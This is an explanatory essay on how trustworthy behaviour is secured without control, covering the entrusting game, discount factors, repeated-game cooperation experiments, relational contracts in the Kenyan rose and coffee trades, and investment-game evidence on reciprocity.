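# Trustworthy behaviour without control: how reciprocity, reputation, community norms, incentives, shared goals and ethical standards work, and when they fail

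## What does it mean to secure trustworthy behaviour without control?

In ordinary life, people often rely on others who could gain by letting them down. A buyer on eBay pays before the parcel arrives, and a client leaves a case to a lawyer whose work the client cannot judge. Economists call these principal-agent relationships. The principal relies on the agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program. These relationships are difficult because the two parties' incentives do not always align and one party knows things the other does not, as the economist Iris Bohnet explained in Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* (2006).

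The familiar way to secure trustworthy behaviour is control, which means watching the agent, limiting what it can do and punishing it if it cheats. Game theorists, economists and philosophers have also studied other ways, including continuing relationships, repaid kindness, reputation, community norms, financial stakes, shared goals and ethical commitments. Trust is the principal's belief that the agent will do what she relies on it to do, together with a willingness to act on that belief. An agent is trustworthy if it honours trust when it could betray it. This definition leaves open why the agent does so, and much of the disagreement in the field is about that question.

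### The entrusting game

The entrusting game is a simple model of this problem. A principal decides whether to entrust something to an agent. If she does, the agent decides whether to honour or betray that trust. The two will never meet again, nobody else will learn what happened, and no court will hear a complaint.

| Outcome | Principal | Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust | 10 | 10 | 20 |
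| Trust, honoured | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Trust, betrayed | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Suppose that both parties care only about their own payoffs, and that each knows this about the other. We can solve the game by starting at the end. Once the principal has handed the thing over, the agent can get 20 by honouring her trust or 30 by betraying it, so it betrays. The immediate gain from betraying, here 10, is the temptation. The principal can foresee that trusting will bring her nothing and not trusting will bring her 10, so she does not trust. The two finish with 20 between them when 40 was available. The agent is worse off too, because it would have earned 20 instead of 10 if it could have bound itself to honour trust.

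Game theorists call such a result an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If the principal trusts the agent and the agent honours that trust, the agent can gain by switching to betrayal. If she trusts him and he betrays her, she can gain by keeping what she has instead. Neither outcome is an equilibrium, so the principal withholds trust in every equilibrium of the single-round game.

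Real agents vary, of course, and a principal seldom knows which sort she has in front of her. Let p be the probability she gives to honour. Trusting then pays her 20p on average, against a certain 10, so she should trust only if p is at least one half. The threshold moves with the stakes. If betrayal cost her a further 10 out of her own pocket, it would rise to two thirds, and if honoured trust paid her 40 it would fall to one quarter. The economist Jon Reiersen (2017), in *Trust as a Booster*, derived the same rule for a market in which both traders can cheat: add the loss from being cheated to the safe payoff, and divide by the payoff from honest trade plus that same loss. (The rule treats betrayal as a gamble like any other, whereas Bohnet told Harvard Magazine that people take risks very differently when the uncertainty comes from another person and not from nature.)

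In Reiersen's model, an untrustworthy trader earns more than a trustworthy one whichever type of partner it meets, so any market good enough to attract honest traders will also attract dishonest ones. The same holds in the entrusting game, where a betrayer gains 30 from being trusted and an honest agent gains 20. An agent's eagerness to be trusted is therefore not evidence that it is trustworthy.

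Most dealings last more than one round, so what the agent expects to earn later may outweigh a temptation now. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's, allowing for the chance that there is no next round. If an agent values next month's money at 95 per cent of this month's and sees an 80 per cent chance that the relationship will last until then, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. A payoff of 20 is then worth about 15 today if it comes next month, and less than 12 if it comes the month after. In a round that the agent knows to be the last, the discount factor is zero and the single-round reasoning applies.

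### Control, and what lies outside it

Control means restricting the agent's options, or monitoring the agent and having the power to penalise it. A restriction removes the branch of the game on which the agent takes 30, while a penalty leaves that branch in place but makes it unattractive. If the principal catches every betrayal, any fine above 10 is enough to deter the agent. If she catches one in four, the fine has to exceed 40, at least for an agent that judges options by their average payoff.

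Control is expensive, and it is rarely complete. Clark (2024), in *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness*, describes the position of someone who has to deal with agents that do not regulate themselves: the only ways to reduce the risk are to avoid them or to spend heavily on directing them. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gave a reason why even heavy spending may not be enough. People need help in looking after most of what they value, including their health and their children, and a helper can only help from a position in which the helper could also do harm. A babysitter without any discretion would be of little use. (Whether control also changes how willingly an agent behaves is a separate question.)

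The alternatives to control leave the agent able to betray. It stays honest either because of a motive of its own or because of something that other people are free to give or withhold, such as further business, a recommendation or their company. A customer who shops elsewhere, for example, takes nothing that belonged to the shop. The alternatives are non-coercive in this narrow sense, though they can still be harsh.

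Some practices are hard to classify. Ostracism falls outside control as long as each person decides separately to stop dealing with the offender, but it becomes control once an authority orders the boycott and penalises anyone who breaks it. Fines are control, whoever imposes them, because they take from the agent something it already had. A village that fines a herder for overgrazing is therefore exercising control, even if the state is not involved. A bond can also deter betrayal: in the entrusting game, with a bond of 11, betrayal yields 19 and honour yields 20. Forfeiting a bond resembles paying a fine, but the agent put up the money in advance, as a condition of a deal it could have refused. Bonds therefore belong with the alternatives to control, although whoever holds the money and rules on whether a betrayal took place has some of a controller's power. The classification is also less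 certain where refusal is unrealistic, for instance if every employer in a trade demands the same bond.

The alternatives to control either penalise betrayal or change what the agent wants. A continuing relationship, a reputation and a bond leave the agent's desires as they were, but make it lose something if it takes the 30 from betrayal. Other alternatives change the agent's desires so that 30 gained by betrayal no longer looks better than an honest 20. Reiersen models this change as a private loss, z, which people who have absorbed a norm of cooperation suffer whenever they cheat a cooperative partner, even if nobody could find out. Betrayal is then worth 30 − z, so the agent honours trust if z is greater than the temptation of 10. Shared goals, ethical standards and a wish to repay kindness all work in this way. Experimental trust games between strangers are a main source of evidence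 for the wish to repay kindness.

Many real arrangements combine sanctions with moral commitment. The political scientist Russell Hardin (2004) observed that in a very small, close society, free-riders face sanctions and members also feel a moral commitment to the group, so cooperation has more causes than it needs. This helps the members, but it makes it harder for a researcher to tell which cause was responsible, or what would be left if the group grew. Hardin expected that a society too large for its members to know one another would need some regulation.

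### Is reliance on incentives trust at all?

The social psychologists Toshio Yamagishi and Midori Yamagishi gave the division its best-known names, assurance and trust, in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994). Assurance is the perception that a partner's incentives lead the partner to cooperate. Trust is a bias in how someone interprets incomplete information about a partner. A merchant who has bought from one supplier for thirty years, in a town where everyone would hear of any cheating, has assurance and may never have needed trust.

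The distinction matters because assurance ties people to their existing partners, who may not be the best available. In the entrusting game, the old partner offers a safe 10 and a stranger offers 20 or nothing. As markets grow, the stranger's offer improves, so people who stay with the old partner miss out on more. People with little general trust stay anyway. Yamagishi and Yamagishi expected this pattern to be stronger in Japan, where they assumed that networks of committed relations play a larger part than in America. Their survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents mostly supported this. The Americans were more trusting of people in general, and the Japanese found it more useful to deal through personal relations.

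Yamagishi pointed out in *Cross-societal experimentation on trust* that those samples were not nationally representative, but a 1982 study with representative samples found a similar gap, with 47 per cent of Americans and 26 per cent of Japanese saying that people can be trusted. Two experiments in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, by Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe, offer some further support. Uncertainty pushed people into committed relations with particular partners, and people with high general trust formed such relations less often. The claim that the networks cause the distrust goes beyond these findings, and survey answers about "most people" are weak evidence for it. Reiersen cites more recent figures that put Japan at 41.6 per cent, well below Norway at 68.1 but far above Trinidad and Tobago, the lowest, at 3.8.

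Hardin uses the word "trust" for much of what Yamagishi calls assurance. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), quoted by the archival research project InterPARES Trust, he describes trust as "encapsulated interest". On this account, I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue and so have your own reason to take my interests seriously. Not every incentive creates trust in this sense. Henry Farrell's *Trust, Distrust, and Power* recalls Hardin's point that if I am holding a gun to your head, there is no trust, even though I have every reason to expect you to obey. Trust of this kind exists between particular people, which limits what it can support. *Cooperation Without Trust?*, by Cook, Hardin and Levi, argues that complex modern societies depend on reliable institutions instead.

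One objection to Hardin's account is that it explains trust away. The philosopher Lawrence Becker thought that this "cognitive" kind of trust reduces to knowledge and power, a view Farrell considers oversimplified. *Trust under bounded rationality* describes a related puzzle, James's "trust paradox", in which changing the rewards so that both parties gain by cooperating removes the need for trust.

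In 1986, Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by defining trust as reliance on another person's good will. Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there and count on new security guards to frighten poisoners off. Baier says they still rely on their fellow shoppers but no longer trust them. The distinction affects how people may fairly react when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but they could not have complained that he had let them down.

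Baier's longest example is a husband who leaves the care of the children to his wife. If he concludes that only fear of sanctions keeps her to her duties, his trust has become reliance on what Baier calls his "threat advantage". A sensible man would then cut his wife's discretion to almost nothing, since she could use any remaining freedom to thwart him and shift the balance of power. The argument is practical as well as moral, because threats secure only the conduct that the person making them can specify and check, and the rest still depends on trust. Baier adds a moral test, which is that a trust relationship is bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about the reliance. Reliance on fear or ignorance usually fails this test, while reliance on love, concern for a common good or professional pride usually passes. She allowed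 for exceptions, such as trust that one's fellow citizens will refrain from open crime, which rests partly on fear and would be less stable without it.

Karen Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, found "good will" too vague to explain trustworthiness. If it means friendly feeling, it excludes too much, and if it includes motives such as honesty and conscientiousness, it means only that the agent has some positive motive. She proposed that a trustworthy agent is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on it as a compelling reason to act. A frightened agent may follow the principal's expectations with great care, but it does so to avoid punishment. If it knows that it won't be punished on a particular occasion, it stops taking care. Jones thinks self-interest fails in the same way, and she takes her example from Hardin's own work. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, the merchant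 Trifonov and an army officer use army funds for private profit, which suits them both while the officer's posting lasts. When the posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that there was ever an arrangement.

Philosophers have not settled this dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* challenges Hardin's account with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He values the relationship, so he serves most of their interests, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why. The entry also describes theories that don't require a particular motive. Margaret Urban Walker holds that what matters is that people act as they should, even if they do so out of fear of penalties. Katherine Hawley holds that people are trustworthy if they behave in accordance with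 their commitments, whatever their motives.

Hardin's example and Jones's argument both imply that an agent that behaves well only because of incentives will stop when the incentives lapse. For a principal deciding whether to entrust something to an agent, this prediction matters more than the choice of word. Until the incentives lapse, such an agent may be impossible to tell apart from one that cares.

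### Three tests

Three questions bring the difference out, and they apply to control as well as to its alternatives.

Reputation, reciprocity and penalties fail when no one can observe the agent. A betrayal that nobody discovers does not damage the agent's reputation, and a partner will not retaliate against one that she mistakes for bad luck. No fine, however large, deters an agent who has no chance of being caught. Reiersen's private cost z is meant for this situation, because the agent bears it whether or not anyone knows.

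A mechanism for securing trustworthy behaviour may not hold in the last round, and Trifonov's conduct shows what can happen when it does not. Mechanisms that work only through future dealings with the same partner stop working when the discount factor reaches zero. Reputation with other people can outlast a single relationship, though, and a bond still gives the agent a reason to behave well if its holder returns it only after the final round. Penalties also still work, as long as the enforcer can reach the agent.

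Trustworthy behaviour may not hold when the temptation is unusually large. If the payoff from betrayal in the entrusting game rises from 30 to 100, the temptation rises from 10 to 80, and a bond of 11 or a private cost of 15 is far too small to offset it. Good motives don't guarantee trustworthiness either. Jones calls the trustworthy agent's reason compelling but deliberately not overriding, and the wife in Baier's example keeps faith only as long as what she would put at risk matters more to her than what she could gain. A long good record is also of little help to the principal. If an agent has honoured trust a hundred times at a temptation of 10, the principal can infer that something holds it back by more than 10, but can't tell how much more.

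## When does a continuing relationship keep an agent honest?

Suppose the principal and the agent play the entrusting game repeatedly, and neither knows which round will be the last. The principal trusts the agent until it betrays her, and never again. An agent that always honours her trust gets 20 in every round. An agent that betrays her gets 30 in that round and 10 in every later round, so it gains 10 once and then loses 10 each round.

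If δ is the agent's discount factor, the later losses are worth 10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ and so on, which adds up to 10δ/(1 − δ). The agent does best to honour trust if that sum is at least as large as the temptation:

10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 1/2.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.76 is well above the threshold of 1/2. Its future losses are worth about 32 today, so it would resist any temptation up to that size. It would give in to a temptation of 80, which takes a discount factor of 8/9 to resist. A better alternative would also raise the threshold. If the agent could earn 15 a round without the principal, instead of 10, it would lose only 5 a round by losing her, and the threshold would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

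Game theorists call this direct reciprocity, meaning that each party treats the other as the other has treated it. Even an agent with no good will has an incentive to be honest, but that incentive depends on the principal finding out if the agent cheats.

Often she doesn't. A mechanic may charge for a new part and leave the old one in, and the car may run well enough for the customer never to know. Let q be the probability that the principal notices any given betrayal, and suppose that she never mistakes honesty for betrayal. The agent still gains 10 at once, but now it suffers the later losses only with probability q:

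q × 10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

If she notices half of all betrayals, the discount factor has to be at least 2/3. If she notices one in ten, it has to be about 0.91, and if she notices none, no agent that discounts the future at all will stay honest for this reason. (The agent could plan a whole series of betrayals, but this leaves the threshold where it is. Each further betrayal offers the same gain and the same risk, so if one does not pay, a series does not pay either.)

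### Why a long future is not enough

Even a very patient agent may never get the chance to be honest. Suppose the principal expects the agent to betray her whenever she trusts it, and the agent intends to. She is right to withhold trust, and the agent gains nothing by changing its intentions because she never trusts it. Permanent distrust is therefore an equilibrium at every discount factor. Other equilibria lie between permanent distrust and full honesty. For example, the agent might betray the principal in every third round. She would average about 13 a round, which is more than the 10 she gets by withholding trust, and the agent would average about 23. If both are patient enough, the threat of ending the relationship keeps them to this pattern, and the principal trusts the agent even in the rounds when she knows it will betray her.

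The general result is the folk theorem. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives a version in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what the others could not prevent them from getting. In the entrusting game, that covers every mixture of outcomes that leaves both parties with more than 10 on average. So honesty can be sustained when the discount factor is above 1/2, but the theory can't be used to predict whether it will come about.

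Most of the experimental evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player is in effect both principal and agent. With the payoffs of the entrusting game, two cooperators would get 20 each, two defectors would get 10 each, and a lone defector would get 30 while the other player got nothing. The threshold for cooperation is again 1/2. To imitate a relationship with no known end, experimenters have a computer decide after each round, with a fixed probability, whether the same pair plays another.

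The first such experiments were discouraging. Roth and Murnighan reported in 1978 that cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 per cent as the probability of another round rose from 0.105 to 0.895, but their subjects played a single repeated game in each condition. Later experimenters let people play many repeated games with changing partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 such papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices, and estimated how often people with different amounts of experience would cooperate in the first round at Roth and Murnighan's payoffs.

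| Estimated first-round cooperation | Another round: 10.5% likely | 50% likely | 89.5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

People seem to have to learn the value of a continuing relationship. Beginners cooperate at moderate rates regardless of how likely the relationship is to last. With practice, they cooperate more when it is likely to last and much less when it isn't.

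Subjects also cooperated more in treatments above the theoretical threshold, where cooperation could be an equilibrium. By the fifteenth game, an average of 53 per cent opened with cooperation in these treatments, against 17 per cent in the others. All treatments with a continuation probability of 0.875 were above the threshold, yet their rates of first-round cooperation in the seventh game ranged from 30 to 86 per cent.

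Part of the explanation is what a player loses by trusting a partner who defects, which the condition for honour leaves out. In an experiment by Dreber and colleagues, which the survey re-analyses, one group played with payoffs equivalent to those of the entrusting game and a continuation probability of 0.75. Cooperating was worthwhile if they thought there was at least a one in three chance that their partner would cooperate until someone defected. A second group faced twice the temptation and twice the loss from being let down. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, but they needed to put that chance at two in three or higher. About 30 per cent of the first group and 64 per cent of the second defected in every round. The groups were small, 22 and 28 people, but the pooled data show the same pattern. By the fifteenth game, the cooperation rate was 63 per cent in treatments where it was worthwhile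 to cooperate with a partner who had an even chance of reciprocating, and 20 per cent in the others.

Breitmoser (2012), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, also puts the point where people reliably start to cooperate well above the classic threshold. Even these refinements leave much of the variation unexplained, and Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko still consider it unclear exactly what determines cooperation in these games.

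Character explains surprisingly little of it. The survey found no robust link between cooperation and altruism, patience, gender or attitude to risk in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. When one team of experimenters asked subjects why they had cooperated, most gave earning the most points in the long run as their main reason. This fits the theory's account of cooperation as a matter of incentive, at least among strangers playing for modest sums in a laboratory. (Whether people repay trust with no future at stake is a separate matter.)

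### How to respond to a betrayal

Never trusting the agent again is the harshest response the principal has, and therefore the best deterrent. But a parcel can go missing even when the seller is honest, and a principal who ends the relationship over it loses 10 in every later round.

She could suspend trust for a while instead. Suspending it for one round doesn't work in the entrusting game, because the agent gains 10 today and loses 10 tomorrow, which is worth less. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.62. With three rounds the requirement falls to about 0.54, close to the 0.5 needed for permanent withdrawal. A short suspension therefore deters a fairly patient agent about as well as a permanent one, and does far less damage after a misunderstanding.

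*Forgiveness in Vertical Relationships* models a similar choice for firms, which must decide how poorly a partner can perform before they end the relationship. A strict standard gives the partner a stronger incentive to perform now, but makes the relationship more likely to end. Forgiveness is worth more when the firms create a lot of value together.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known alternative to permanent withdrawal is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the partner did last. A single mistake can disrupt it. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and Anna defects by accident. In the next round, Ben copies her defection while Anna copies his earlier cooperation. Then Anna defects and Ben cooperates, and they keep alternating until another accident either restores cooperation or locks both into defection. Ben would do better to overlook Anna's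 first defection if his discount factor is above 1/2, so tit-for-tat also relies on a threat that a calculating player would rather not carry out.

Win-stay, lose-shift avoids this trap. Its user repeats the last move after a good payoff (20 or 30) and switches after a bad one (10 or 0). After Anna's accidental defection, she has 30 and defects again, while Ben has 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 10 and switch back, so cooperation resumes after one round of mutual defection. That one round is a very light penalty for deliberate defection. At these payoffs, the defector gains 10 and loses 10 a round later, which benefits anyone who discounts the future. Against a partner who always defects, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round and gets nothing in those rounds.

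Permanent withdrawal performs worst when mistakes are common. If two players use it and each makes a mistake once in a hundred rounds, their cooperation will last about 50 rounds on average.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey compared the strategies people used in 17 treatments where players could see each other's moves perfectly. In 15 of them, constant defection, permanent withdrawal and tit-for-tat together accounted for most of the strategies. Win-stay, lose-shift did well in some computer simulations, but never more than a small share of people used it. Breitmoser disputes these findings, arguing that experienced players mostly randomise after the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that constant defection, constant cooperation, permanent withdrawal and two versions of tit-for-tat exactly fit the play in 84 per cent of the later games that lasted beyond one round.

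People become more forgiving when moves can go wrong. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the computer had a one-in-eight chance of reversing each choice, and both players saw only the resulting moves, not the intended ones. Many subjects waited for two or three apparent defections before retaliating, or returned to cooperation after punishing for a while. In the survey's figures, tit-for-tat and more elaborate strategies that begin with cooperation made up 47 per cent of play without such errors and 74 per cent with them.

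A principal who can't tell betrayal from bad luck must sometimes withdraw trust even from an agent she believes is honest. If she always accepted bad luck as an excuse, the agent could betray her every time and blame luck.

### When both sides know the end

A known final round can remove the agent's incentive to be honest, even in earlier rounds. Suppose that both parties care only about their own payoffs, each knows this about the other, and both know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Round ten is then the same as a single-round game, so the principal will not trust the agent in it. Since the agent has no trust in round ten to lose, it would also betray her in round nine if she trusted it. The same reasoning applies to round eight and so on back to the first. Even a hundred rounds would support no more trust than one if both parties knew the number in advance.

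This argument doesn't apply when the ending is uncertain, because no round is known to be the last. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games of the same expected length that had a fixed number of rounds. People cooperated significantly more when the ending was random. Engle-Warnick and Slonim studied repeated trust games, which are much closer to the entrusting game, and found that after about forty repeated games, principals trusted more and agents betrayed less if the ending was uncertain. But Lugovskyy and colleagues found no such difference in the overall level of contributions to a common fund.

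Still, people cooperate a good deal even when they know which round is the last. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) asked whether this cooperation unravels as people gain experience, because earlier studies had conflicting results. They re-analysed data on 340 subjects from five experiments and then ran their own, in which subjects played 20 or 30 repeated games of four or eight rounds each, with either a mild or a strong temptation to defect.

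In the eight-round games with a mild temptation, first-round cooperation rose with experience to nearly 90 per cent. Subjects were learning to cooperate up to a certain round and defect from then on. Once they had settled on this plan, the first defection came earlier from game to game, in line with backward reasoning, but the change was so slow that it had not reached the first round after thirty games. Simulations based on the subjects' own learning suggested that some cooperation could survive for a very long time where the payoffs favoured it.

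A longer game seems to sustain cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from cooperating in it. Embrey and colleagues tested whether the difficulty of reasoning back from the last round could explain the effect instead. They matched an eight-round game with a strong temptation to defect to a four-round game with a mild one, so that cooperating required the same confidence in one's partner in both. If difficulty of reasoning were the cause, the longer game should have produced more cooperation, but first-round cooperation was about the same in the two, mostly between 40 and 60 per cent.

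An announced ending is therefore dangerous for a principal, though conduct worsens less suddenly than the theory predicts. Agents like the merchant Trifonov, who kept the officer's money once the posting was over, betray at the end, while more calculating agents betray shortly before it. Doubt about which kind of agent one is facing can sustain good conduct for a while.

### Relational contracts

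More money depends on this mechanism in business relationships than anywhere else. Economists call an informal agreement a relational contract when the parties keep it because the relationship is worth more to them than cheating would be. A boss may promise a bonus for work that no court could assess, or a supplier may agree to help out in a crisis that nobody can describe in advance. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) explain in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that a formal contract has to set out its terms beforehand in a form that an outsider can check afterwards, while a relational contract can depend on things that only the two parties see. The parties can also adapt a relational contract as they learn more, but no outsider can enforce it.

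Such an agreement must therefore enforce itself. According to Baker and colleagues, the future relationship has to be valuable enough that neither side wants to break its promise. The arithmetic is the same as in the entrusting game. If a buyer gains S more per period from the relationship than from its next best option, and the interest rate per period is r, all its future gains are worth S/r today. Its promise to pay a bonus b is credible only if b is no larger than S/r. For example, a buyer that gains 10 a month, at a monthly interest rate of 5 per cent, can credibly promise a bonus of up to 200.

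*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) extended the analysis to cases in which one party cannot see how hard the other works or what the work costs. The gap between the largest and smallest payments that depend on performance cannot exceed the discounted value of what the two parties together gain by continuing. This limits how strongly a relational contract can motivate anyone. When effort is hidden, it also leads to just two levels of pay, with or without a bonus, because finer gradations would make less effective use of the limited range of payments the parties can credibly promise.

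Ownership can change how tempting it is to break a promise. In the model of Baker and colleagues, a supplier makes a good and the buyer promises a bonus if it turns out well. If the supplier is an employee, the buyer already owns the good and can keep it without paying the bonus. An independent supplier owns the good, so a buyer that breaks its promise must still pay at least what the good would fetch elsewhere to get it. This protects the supplier, but also encourages the supplier to spend effort making the good attractive to other buyers. Which arrangement supports the better informal agreement depends on the case. A good fallback can also be harmful in the model, because parties who can do tolerably well in the open market after a breach may be unable to sustain a relationship that would have served both of them better.

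*Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (2004), by Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr, describes a laboratory market in which such relationships formed. Buyers offered a price and asked for a certain quality, and sellers could then deliver whatever quality they liked. When traders kept the same identification number throughout, many buyers stayed with reliable sellers, paid them generously and dropped those who delivered poor quality. When the numbers changed every period, so that nobody could recognise an old partner, trade was mostly one-off and quality was low. In a third version, the experimenters enforced the promised quality, so traders had little reason to form lasting relationships and mostly did not. The buyers who formed relationships did so on their own initiative, and the threat that kept quality high was only that they would buy from someone else.

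### Roses and coffee

The value of a relationship is harder to measure outside the laboratory, because honest partners leave no record of what they could have gained by cheating. Macchiavello and Morjaria found a way to measure it in the Kenyan rose trade, which they describe in *Relational Contracts* (2023). Growers can send their roses to an auction in the Netherlands, which inspects the flowers and guarantees payment, or sell directly to foreign buyers with whom they have a long-standing arrangement. Direct trade is cheaper, but both sides can cheat. A buyer can claim that the roses arrived wilted and refuse to pay, and no court could easily establish the truth. A grower can sell the promised roses at auction when the price there is high.

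The auction price measures how much a grower and a buyer could gain in total by breaking their agreement. Suppose the grower has promised 1,000 roses at 20 cents each and the auction price rises to 28 cents. The grower could gain 80 dollars by selling the roses at auction instead, and the buyer could gain 200 dollars by taking them and not paying. These gains add up to 280 dollars, which is what the roses would fetch at auction. If the relationship survives the week, its future must be worth at least 280 dollars to the two of them combined.

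The temptation to break an agreement is strongest in the week of Valentine's Day, when auction prices run about 40 per cent above average and growers ship more than usual. If a relationship's future value is only just enough to keep the partners honest that week, a slightly higher auction price should make them trade proportionally fewer roses to limit the temptation. The data were consistent with this, so Macchiavello and Morjaria treated the Valentine's trade as a measure of the relationship's full value. On average, that value was 384 per cent of weekly turnover, or nearly four weeks of trade. They warn against reading this as a sign of a healthy market, because if it takes so much future value to keep partners honest, many useful but less valuable relationships probably never start.

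Unexpected violence after Kenya's 2007 election provided a further test. Many growers could not harvest everything they had promised, so they had to choose which buyers to disappoint. They were most reliable in relationships of middling age. If only a relationship's value mattered, they would have been most reliable in the oldest ones, since value increased with age. The researchers argue that a young relationship was not yet worth the sacrifice, and that in an old one the grower had already proved reliable. This suggests that growers were also building a reputation for reliability with each buyer, which the simple repeated game leaves out.

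Exporters can break agreements when the temptation is larger than anyone planned for, as happened in the coffee trade. Blouin and Macchiavello studied 800 advance sales by more than 300 coffee exporters in 21 countries. Some contracts fixed the price, and others let it follow the world market. When the world price rose unexpectedly, only exporters with fixed-price contracts could gain by selling to someone else instead. Defaults became more common on those contracts after such surprises, but not on the others. By Macchiavello and Morjaria's account of the study, about half of all defaults were probably deliberate rather than caused by an inability to deliver. Some exporters defaulted after the harvest, when the coffee was already in the warehouse and the farmers had been paid.

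Defaults were rare, and long-standing partners were more willing to fix the price, presumably because they had more to lose. Exporters without such a relationship had to carry the price risk themselves. Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that the average exporter's output was 16 per cent lower than it would have been with perfect contract enforcement. Buyers did not always leave after a breach. One told the researchers that enforcing a contract was almost impossible and that refusing to buy again was not always a good choice, so the firm usually accepted a new price.

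Relationships also weaken when one side finds better options, as the theory predicts. In Sierra Leone, ice retailers used to serve their most loyal fishing boats first when ice was scarce. When a second ice manufacturer entered the market, supply increased and these relationships broke down, until retailers and boats rebuilt them around trade credit. Similarly, after the 2008 financial crisis, the less major American airlines could expect to gain from their whole relationship with a regional partner, the more likely they were to drop that partner from a route.

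The honesty that a continuing relationship sustains between partners may harm outsiders. Macchiavello and Morjaria describe a study of Colombia's electricity market in which a group of firms appears to have kept prices high by each giving up quick profits for the sake of later ones. When the authorities announced a reform that would make this arrangement harder to sustain, the firms' bids collapsed immediately, before the reform took effect.

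## Do people repay trust when they have nothing to gain by it?

A self-interested agent betrays the principal in a single round of the entrusting game, and a principal who foresees this keeps what she has. This prediction fails if enough agents have a reciprocal preference, a wish to repay kindness or unkindness even when they gain nothing by it. People also repay favours to keep a profitable relationship going, so experimenters who want to isolate the preference make sure the players will never deal with each other again.

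### The investment game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the standard test in 1995. They divided students between two rooms and gave each student ten dollars. A student in the first room, the principal, could send any part of it to an anonymous partner in the second room, the agent. The experimenters tripled the amount sent. The agent then returned as much of the tripled money as they liked, and the game ended. Nobody, including the experimenters, could link a decision to a name. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* explains that this design ruled out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment.

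If the principal sends everything and the agent returns 20 dollars, both finish with 20, as they do when the agent honours trust in the entrusting game. An agent who returns nothing finishes with 40, so the temptation is 20 dollars, compared with 10 in the entrusting game.

Selfish players would send and return nothing, but 30 of the 32 principals sent money, and the average was $5.16. On average, principals got back about 30 per cent of the tripled money, which was 50 cents less than they had sent. Of the 28 agents whose principals had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned more than the principal had sent and another 12 returned a dollar or nothing.

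*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, principals sent about half of their money and agents returned a little more than a third of what they received. When the experimenter triples the money sent, returning a third repays the principal's stake, so trust roughly breaks even. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov, 2006) quotes the economist Colin Camerer's similar conclusion that a net return of around zero "seems fairly robust".

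The averages depend a good deal on how the experimenter runs the game. Principals send less when payment is random or when their partner is simulated. They also send less in Africa than in North America. Agents return less if they are students or if they play both roles. The size of the multiplier also matters, but accounts of the result conflict. The highlights published with *Trust games* link a lower multiplier to lower returns, while *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reports that returns fell when the multiplier rose from two to three. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 runs of the game by Johnson and Mislin, attributed about 40 per cent of the variance in trust and 30 per cent of the variance in trustworthiness to changes in experimental procedure.

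Results vary even more when the agent has only two options, as in the entrusting game. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe two studies in which a principal could keep five dollars or hand them to an agent, who received 20 dollars and either returned ten or kept everything. Principals expected 45 per cent of agents to return the money in one study and 59 per cent in the other, but 79 and 90 per cent did. In a two-option game run by Cox and Deck, which EconPort also summarises, 13 of the 17 agents who were trusted kept everything. Trust pays in the entrusting game if at least half of agents honour it, so it would pay to trust agents like those in the first two studies but not agents like Cox and Deck's.

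### What does the money returned measure?

In *What Does the Trust Game Measure?*, the philosopher Jason D'Cruz (2025) argues that researchers are not justified in treating the return of money in the classic game as a sign of trustworthiness, because the player's motive is unclear. The player may want to repay trust, but they may also be generous to everyone, or feel uncomfortable leaving with 40 dollars while their partner leaves with none.

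These motives lead to different behaviour outside the laboratory. An agent who dislikes inequality has little reason to repay a principal who is richer than they are. Bejarano and colleagues (2025), in *When the rich do not trust the newly rich*, found that agents returned less when they had less money than the principals. An agent who cares about appearances has a reason to repay only when someone else can see the decision. The evidence on this is mixed. Dunning and colleagues report that agents honoured trust less often when the decision was completely private, but the meta-analysis found no significant effect of hiding decisions from the experimenter.

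Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, tried to separate the motives by comparing the investment game with two variants. In one, agents could not return anything, so principals could not hope for repayment. In the other, principals made no decision, and Cox gave each pair the sums that a pair in the investment game had held after the principal's move. These agents faced the same inequality as those in the investment game but had no favour to repay.

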